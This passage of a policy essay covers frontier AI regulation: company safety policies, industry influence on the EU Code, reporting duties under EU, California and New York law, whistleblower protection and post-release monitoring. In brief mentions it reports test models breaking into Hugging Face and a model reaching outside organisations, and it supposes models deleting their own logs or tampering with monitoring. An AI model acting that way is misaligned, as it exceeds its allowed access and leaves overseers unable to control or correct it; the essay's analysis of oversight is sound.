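Enforcement became stronger over these two years, but at every step the company kept the power to decide how much risk is too much. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had expected company policies to influence regulation in this way. One said that announcements like Anthropic's "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful, and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

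### Anthropic's rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pledge to pause development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly written that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

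A serious argument for the change is that a company stopping alone loses customers and staff, and the public may be no safer if less careful companies carry on. But any developer can make this argument whenever the race is close, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most.

The rewrite has different consequences under each rule. The Seoul commitments have no exception for close competition, so a signatory that continued with a model above its thresholds because its rivals were doing so would break its word, but would face no legal consequence. SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework but lets the developer change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with SB 53, so the new policy did not automatically change its duties in California. But nothing in the law would stop a company from making the same change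 to its SB 53 framework.

The EU Code is harder to weaken, because a signatory's commitment not to proceed is in the Code itself, and a company can't remove it by rewriting its own policy. A signatory could still loosen its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to defend the change to the AI Office. The Code also often refers to the "state of the art". If the leading companies all became less careful, officials would find it harder to insist that the state of the art was stricter than what those companies did.

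Lawmakers like to copy company practice because it shows that a rule is workable, but that practice reflects only what companies were willing to do in a particular year. Companies that expect their current practice to become the legal minimum also have a reason to promise less before the law passes. Lawmakers can partly avoid these problems by writing the essential duty into the law itself. A duty on every developer would also partly address Anthropic's concern about competitors, at least those the law can reach.

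### Who drafted the EU Code

The Commission asked 13 independent experts, most of them academics, to draft the code of practice. They led four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). The work began in September 2024 and went through three drafts. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it in August.

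The Code is voluntary, and law firms have described its legal value differently. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) cites the Commission's promise of "increased legal certainty" for companies that sign, while Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that it does not provide legal certainty. Both firms agree that following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. A signatory gets a simpler way to show compliance, but not the presumption of compliance that comes with a listed European standard.

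Developers had more access to the drafters than most participants did. They attended the general meetings and had separate workshops with the chairs. When it set up the process, the Commission explained that the Code was mainly addressed to model providers, and promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants. It also hired consultancies to help run the process.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these arrangements had let large technology companies weaken the Code. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the groups say had privileged access. The groups also alleged that the consultancies had conflicts of interest, and in June they took that complaint to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration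 by EU bodies. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that, according to the groups, the Commission had still not responded to the complaint by then.

The explanation for the workshops is reasonable but incomplete. People who write rules for testing models should talk to those who test them, and a meeting of 1,000 people is a poor place to discuss technical detail or trade secrets. But a charity that only sees the minutes can't answer a company's claim before the drafters act on it. Nemitz and Oueslati also object to the timing, because the Commission gave a few leading American companies special access near the end, when outsiders had little time to respond.

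It is harder to show that this access changed the text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", so Meta wanted a weaker Code. But it refused to sign the final one, so it evidently didn't get everything it wanted. Companies also thought the process favoured their opponents. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the rules as overly prescriptive. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that the US Mission to the EU also opposed the Code, in a letter to the Commission. A provision that became weaker between drafts could therefore reflect a company workshop, diplomatic pressure, or the chairs' own view that it was unworkable.

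### Capture through information

The complaint about the consultancies concerns a familiar kind of regulatory capture, in which people have a financial reason to favour an industry. The complaint about the workshops raises the less obvious possibility that an honest, independent official who is determined to protect the public will still write a rule that suits the industry, because almost everything the official knows about the subject came from companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they don't understand technology turn to dominant companies for expertise, and that these companies have interests of their own.

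Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how companies can come to dominate the information that American agencies use to write rules. An agency that proposes a rule must consider all the comments it receives, and the law puts almost no limit on how much anyone may submit. Companies with plenty of lawyers and engineers can send hundreds of letters, studies and objections. Officials must deal with them all, partly because a company may later sue over a point they overlooked. Smaller groups cannot keep up with the growing record and drop out, which leaves officials with the companies' facts and objections.

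This can happen without anyone bribing or threatening an official. In Wagner's account, the companies don't have to intend it, because each may just be protecting its interests on a technical point. She calls the underlying problem "filter failure" because the law doesn't require participants to select and condense what they submit.

Her evidence comes mainly from environmental rules, which she later examined with two colleagues. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Law students went through the agency's records and counted its contacts with each group. Before the EPA published a proposal, it had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Industry therefore had about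 120 contacts for every one by a public-interest group. (The article gives a ratio of at least 170, which doesn't follow from these averages.)

Industry had another 86 written exchanges per rule that involved formal requests for information. The EPA needed data about factories, and their owners had it. About half of industry's recorded contacts before the proposal may therefore reflect the agency's need for data more than lobbying. The requests still gave companies early notice that the EPA was working on a rule, which public-interest groups may not have had.

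The imbalance continued when the EPA asked the public for comments. Industry sent 81% of them and public-interest groups 4%. Industry commented on every rule, while public-interest groups commented on fewer than half. The EPA changed an average of 13 points per rule in response to significant comments, and 83% of the changes weakened the rule.

These figures are good evidence of unequal participation but weaker evidence of influence. The EPA's summaries generally didn't show which companies had asked for a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry wanted weaker rules and public-interest groups wanted stronger ones. They counted changes without measuring their importance, so an extra month to file a form could count as much as a higher limit on emissions. The EPA might also have proposed strict rules because it expected to soften them later. For the period before the proposal,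 when industry's advantage was greatest, there was no earlier text to compare with the proposal, so nobody can say how much the contacts changed it.

Other fields may be less one-sided. An earlier study of 40 rules from four US agencies, which Wagner and colleagues cite, found that businesses sent 57% of the comments. But observers generally regard the EPA as resistant to the usual forms of capture, such as cosy relationships and job offers, so if industry dominates there, the procedure is probably part of the reason.

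### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from governments, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. Information management usually means withholding facts, for example about training data.

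Information overload, the mechanism at the centre of Wagner's theory, came up in only one interview. AI companies seem to gain more from withholding information than from overwhelming officials with it. A government that applied Wagner's reforms to AI unchanged might therefore solve the wrong problem, since filtering excess information does not help officials who have too little. Those officials need to compel disclosure or collect the facts independently.

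Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, and the interviewees disagreed about what the public interest required. The sample was small and not random, and it left out current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. The interviews help show what informed observers worried about before most AI rules existed, but they cannot show how often companies capture policy.

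The interviewees worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three interviews discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, a common accusation against large developers that call for rules. This fits the claim in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, and adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could also try to influence one for their own benefit. Drafters who talk only to AI companies and their critics might overlook this risk.

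*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test of whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than those from other groups. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. University commenters cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

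Businesses wrote only about 27% of the comments, far below industry's share in the air pollution study, although this figure leaves out trade associations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture through information. They counted only written comments sent through the official channel, and did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. A company may cite few sources because its most persuasive evidence is its own experience, which no outsider can check. It may also prefer to make its case in private. In 2023, 77% of high-level European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues.

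Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) also looked for signs of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, using news coverage of major AI events to map the methods that companies use. They found 27 patterns familiar from industries such as tobacco and oil, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that a method is in use, but they tend to cover the most visible lobbying and rarely establish how a rule would have differed without it.

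A book on regulatory capture from the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, argues that past claims of capture were often greatly exaggerated because they left out agencies' defences against it, including courts, the press and public comment periods. But these defences may be weaker than they look. Wagner's later study of the same 90 air pollution rules, *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts reviewed only 8% of them. Courts are even less likely to review a voluntary standard, since nobody has to obey it.

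### Writing rules with industry's help

Officials argue, with good reason, that rules written without industry knowledge don't work. Wagner and colleagues quote an EPA official who said that if the agency relied on textbooks, it would write "rules that are ridiculous" because it didn't understand what it was regulating. The danger is at least as great with AI. For example, a standard might require developers to log every step an agent takes. The developers' engineers would know how much data this would produce and whether the logs would reveal customers' secrets, but the standards body might not.

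This justifies asking companies for facts, but it is a weaker reason for letting them propose the wording. In practice, companies that do one tend to do the other. The same study quotes a company official who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page document that included a draft regulation and supporting data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". An agency that receives a finished draft saves a lot of work, but it also takes on the company's view of which problems matter.

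One remedy is to pay for other people to take part. The EU already funds a few organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work, although they have no vote on the final text. For AI, the money would have to cover people who can follow a technical argument over several years, and perhaps computing power for their own tests. Wagner suggests appointing advocates for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented. It would be better for an independent body to choose them, because the government could pick undemanding ones. Paying for more participants does little good if they join after the important decisions have been made. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone drafts a law may matter most, because it determines the law's basic shape.

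Publishing comments is cheaper, and NIST already does it for many of its drafts. It lets outsiders check a company's claims and compare them with what the company says elsewhere. But it covers only the formal stage. If the EPA had published only formal comments, readers would have missed the 84 earlier contacts per rule. Agencies and standards bodies could keep a searchable public log of contacts from the day they start work on a document, with trade secrets removed. The log would show who had access, but it wouldn't give anyone else the knowledge to challenge their claims. Most of the experts in Wei's study doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence, and one thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly.

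Wagner proposes a larger role for courts, in which judges would defer more to an agency when a wide range of groups has taken a vigorous part in making the rule. This would give the agency a reason to find missing participants before it finished. The Commission could apply the same idea to AI standards without going to court, by asking who took part in drafting a standard before listing it. It would then look more closely at a standard written almost entirely by developers' employees.

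Governments can deal most directly with companies' control of the facts by making their own measurements. If developers say a safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests, an institute that has tested it can tell the drafting committee whether this is true. Wei and colleagues mention full funding for NIST as a way to reduce its reliance on industry expertise. CAISSI's findings would also have to reach the people writing the standard, which is difficult while it does not publish them.

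Even when measurements settle how well a safeguard works, someone still has to decide how much risk the public should accept. The frameworks, the Code and SB 53 all leave that decision largely to developers. A standards committee with better data could recommend a limit, but its members have no special authority to choose one for everybody else. Elected lawmakers have that authority, and they could set the limit themselves or tell a regulator how to set it.

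## Laws that require developers to report to governments

Lawmakers have mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they have been more willing to demand information. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on their models. Britain has no such law in force. The United States imposed the first reporting requirement, which lasted less than fifteen months.

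### The American reports of 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden turned to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to use that law to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The company had to report:

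- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model), and how it protected them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what it had done to make the model safer.

Until the department set its own criteria, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

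Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and capacity of those clusters. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about a month. With a list of these clusters, officials could tell that a company had the means to train a covered model even if it had not reported training one. The order also called for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

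Until NIST issued guidance, the order required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they had done on subjects such as biological weapons, but it didn't require them to do any. A company that expected bad results could therefore avoid reporting them by not testing.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. It would have required companies to report each quarter on their plans for the next six months and to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. He could end the reporting requirement on his own because Congress had never voted on it. Little is publicly known about what companies had reported by then or what officials did with the information.

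### Information duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. Under Article 53, each company must write technical documentation on the model's design, training process, training data, computing power and energy used in training, and test results, and keep it up to date. The company has to hand over this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. It must also publish a summary of its training content and give information to businesses that build on the model.

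The EU AI Act classifies the most capable models as having "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets this threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their use of computing power in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

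Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The American order did not require developers to evaluate their models.

If the documents leave questions unanswered, the Commission can request them in full under Article 91, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are still insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

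Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can start this process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model has systemic risk but has not been designated as such. The scientists can draw on published research and their own tests, so they may notice something that no developer has reported.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that breaks these rules, ignores a request, gives misleading or incomplete answers, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan notes.

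### The model report

Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice commit to giving the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they put the model on the market. They may leave out only what national security law protects. The AI Act itself does not mention this report.

The model report describes the model, its expected uses, the risks the company found and the safeguards it chose. The company must explain why it judged the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The company also includes any reports it has from outside evaluators. It updates the model report at least every six months for its most capable models.

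For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these to see whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly worded task. Five samples are far too few to reveal rare behaviour, but the Office can ask for more.

The Office may receive the report on the day of release, so it may not have time to object beforehand. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, can choose another way to show that it complies.

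### The first European requests

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

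Some of the requests were for training-data summaries and went to the more than 30 companies that had neither published one nor joined informal talks with the Office. Others covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they include Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

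It is not entirely clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes requests about models as legally binding. But Mätzler reports that these requests were titled "Simple request for information", and companies have no duty to answer a simple request when it concerns AI systems rather than models. The Act's text supports Mondaq's reading, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

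By October the Office had moved on to particular incidents, questioning OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. In that situation, the American and British institutes could only have asked the companies again.

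Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. According to Arab48, Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrower reading prevails, companies could refuse to answer questions about the pre-market stage, when some of the worst escapes have happened.

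The Office also needs somewhere to test models before it can make much use of its power to evaluate them. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act closely follows SB 53. Both laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

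Both laws cover "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough, so companies that already publish detailed ones have little new to write. The bigger change is that a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is now illegal, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

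Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A developer would not have to report that its model had helped thousands of criminals steal $100,000 each in separate frauds.

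The public reports cover models that a company releases to others. A large developer also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer can choose another reasonable schedule. In New York, it goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must approve any other schedule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says that office may pass the summaries on to other agencies.

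These summaries are the only regular reports on internal deployment that either state receives, and they depend on what the developer decides to assess. Suppose a company checks whether an internal model could help with biological weapons, but not whether it could tamper with the company's monitoring. Its summary would cover the first risk and might not mention the second. An attentive official could notice the omission, because the company's framework has to explain how it manages the risk of models getting around oversight. But neither law gives the state office an explicit right to see the full assessment. New York's office can, however, write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

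| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | General-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Content | Technical documentation, training-data summary, notice of models with systemic risk; model reports from Code signatories | Safety framework, report at each release, summaries of internal risk assessments | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years |
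| Recipient | AI Office, national authorities, businesses that use the model; the public for the data summary | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal risks | The public; Department of Financial Services for internal risks and ownership |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Developers may redact public documents; internal summaries are exempt from public records law | Same as California |
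| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

All three laws also require incident reports, but their penalties differ. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of $600 million, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. The American laws probably rely more on the embarrassment of a lawsuit than on fines.

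### Employees who report

Companies write all the reports described so far. A company might truthfully state that its safety team tested a model for biological risk and that managers judged the risk acceptable. An employee could add that the team asked for six weeks and got four days, or that it advised against release. The report would be accurate without either fact, and officials would have no reason to ask about them. Protecting employees who speak up is therefore one of the few ways governments can learn whether a company did the work its report describes.

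SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

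This leaves out many people who might notice a problem. An engineer with no safety duties, or a contractor, could find that a model has been deleting its own logs. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report a suspected breach of the law, but what worries them may be legal. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which covers reports of illegal conduct and of substantial dangers to public health or safety.

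The EU protects a wider group, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors and former staff. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. The Office could learn from a tip which document to request under Article 91. But most leading developers have their main offices in the United States, and it is doubtful that the directive could do much to protect engineers there.

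Legal protection can't remove all of the risk to employees who report. If only five people knew about a test, the company can guess who talked. An employee may also own shares that would lose value if the report became public. Employees can be wrong or know only some of the facts, so a regulator should treat a tip as a reason to request records rather than as proof.

### Thresholds for models or companies

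All three laws cover developers based on computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should instead cover companies that spend heavily on AI, for example more than $1 billion a year on research and development.

Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and it may be becoming a worse one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from a different training method and from the time it spent working on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, yet its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will also cover models far behind the frontier, and officials will waste time on them.

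The total number of operations is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training run, 2 × 10²⁵ for later training, and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ without data generation, just below the American threshold, but including it raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The AI Act's preamble includes the operations used to generate artificial data. New York's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention data generation.

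Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law named the dangerous abilities directly, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

Their best argument is that many risks come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might store a valuable training method carelessly, fail to vet its staff, or run hundreds of small models that are dangerous only in combination. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

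A spending threshold has problems too. A small company could copy a larger one's methods and build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. Companies could also dispute which salaries count as spending on AI research. But a spending threshold is better than the revenue test that California and New York use. A start-up that had raised billions and sold nothing would escape most duties in both states, even if it was running a very capable model internally.

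A law could reasonably combine the two approaches. Duties about security, internal use and staff would depend on the company, while duties to hand over test results would depend on the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some room for this, since they want less emphasis on rules for models but would not abolish them. Someone also has to keep any threshold current. In California, this begins with the Department of Technology, which advises lawmakers on the law's scope, according to the California Legislature's staff analysis *SB 53*.

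### Cost, secrecy and staff

The direct cost of these reports is probably small for a large developer. California requires it to maintain one framework, write a report for each release and send about four summaries a year. New York will also charge large developers for the running costs of its office. Reporting can also take staff time away from testing, because the people who can explain a model's test results are often the ones who should be running the next tests.

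California requires developers to publish information that the EU requires them to disclose directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A public report lets researchers and competitors look for mistakes, but it has to leave out more than a confidential one to protect trade secrets. New York lets developers redact trade secrets and security details without state approval, as long as they describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

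The state offices may find it harder to evaluate the reports than to keep up with their number. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. If each sent four summaries a year, an office would receive 20 to 40, which one official could read in a few weeks. Judging the quality of an assessment takes someone who has done similar work. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's financial regulator has long supervised companies but has no long experience of testing AI models, and the fees should help it hire people who do.

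The EU has more expert help. Its scientific panel has 60 members, according to Arab48, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its evaluations. But the EU also has much more to read, because it supervises every general-purpose model on the European market.

### One federal rule or several state ones

Technology companies would prefer to report once, to the federal government, under a law that pre-empts (overrides) state rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he warns that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most.

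CCIA estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives almost no information about the cost of reporting on frontier models. The patchwork of state laws on frontier reporting is still small. California and New York require nearly the same documents, and neither law covers small businesses unless they train enormous models.

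Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, proposed a bill that would have combined a safety plan with a plan for protecting children. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Fiefia says that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted, and that Congress can learn from the different rules they try. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of the California and New York laws. His disagreement with the industry is therefore partly about what should happen until Congress acts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft of June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for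 three years. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he spoke to the panel that Keith covered.

By early December 2026, Congress had not pre-empted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the agency has no such authority. The Justice Department and xAI also sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

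The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing state laws would stand.

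In November Trahan proposed replacing this with a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which improves the floor's chances in Congress, but President Trump can veto it.

A federal floor would also need a way to compare state laws with the federal one. If the federal law required yearly audits and yearly summaries of internal risks, California's law would be weaker on audits but stricter on summaries, which it requires every quarter. Congress would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual requirements, and that choice might determine whether California could keep its quarterly summaries.

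## How governments learn what happens after a system is released

Pre-release reports and test results go out of date as developers update a model and customers connect it to new tools. People may also use it in ways that no tester thought to try. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that include ChatGPT encouraging paranoia and giving dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A chatbot can encourage a delusion gradually over weeks of conversation, which a test made up of single questions would miss.

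Even an unchanged model can behave unexpectedly. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that a model may respond differently to identical inputs, and that controlled tests can't reproduce the variety of real use.

Agents make this worse because a long job gives them more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, regardless of what happened earlier. It would go wrong in about 2% of 20-step tests but in about 39% of 500-step jobs. Real agents sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes build on it, so testers can't reliably work out the risk of a long job from short tests.

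### NIST's study of monitoring

NIST published Rao and colleagues' study in March 2026 as AI 800-4. CAISI had held three workshops in April and May 2025 for staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 experts from universities and industry. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring, which a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes could apply like this:

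- **Functionality:** are the summaries still accurate?
- **Operations:** does the service stay up?
- **Human factors:** do doctors still read the original notes?
- **Security:** can anyone trick the model into revealing records?
- **Compliance:** does the system obey privacy law?
- **Large-scale impacts:** are patients better off?

Workshop participants complained that there were no accepted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Some didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Even when people know what to look for, no single party has all the information. A developer may not know what a customer's software does with a model's answers, a customer may not know what the developer has changed, and an employer may not know that its staff use AI tools through personal accounts. Privacy law and promises to business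 customers can prevent these parties from pooling their records.

Access to records can determine whether an investigation succeeds. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

Participants also pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents and to the cost of monitoring, especially for long agent tasks. Some harms don't fit in an incident log. If a model gives thousands of people slightly worse financial advice, the total loss could be large, yet nobody may notice an incident. Developers often can't see the effects of their open-weight models because other people run the copies.

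The study provides a good list of problems but can't show how common each one is, because it collects opinions and published findings. It also offers no guidance on how to monitor, though practitioners repeatedly asked for it. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out.

### Testing DeepSeek without permission

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). CAISI needed no consent to test them. It ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not see the questions or change the models during the test. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

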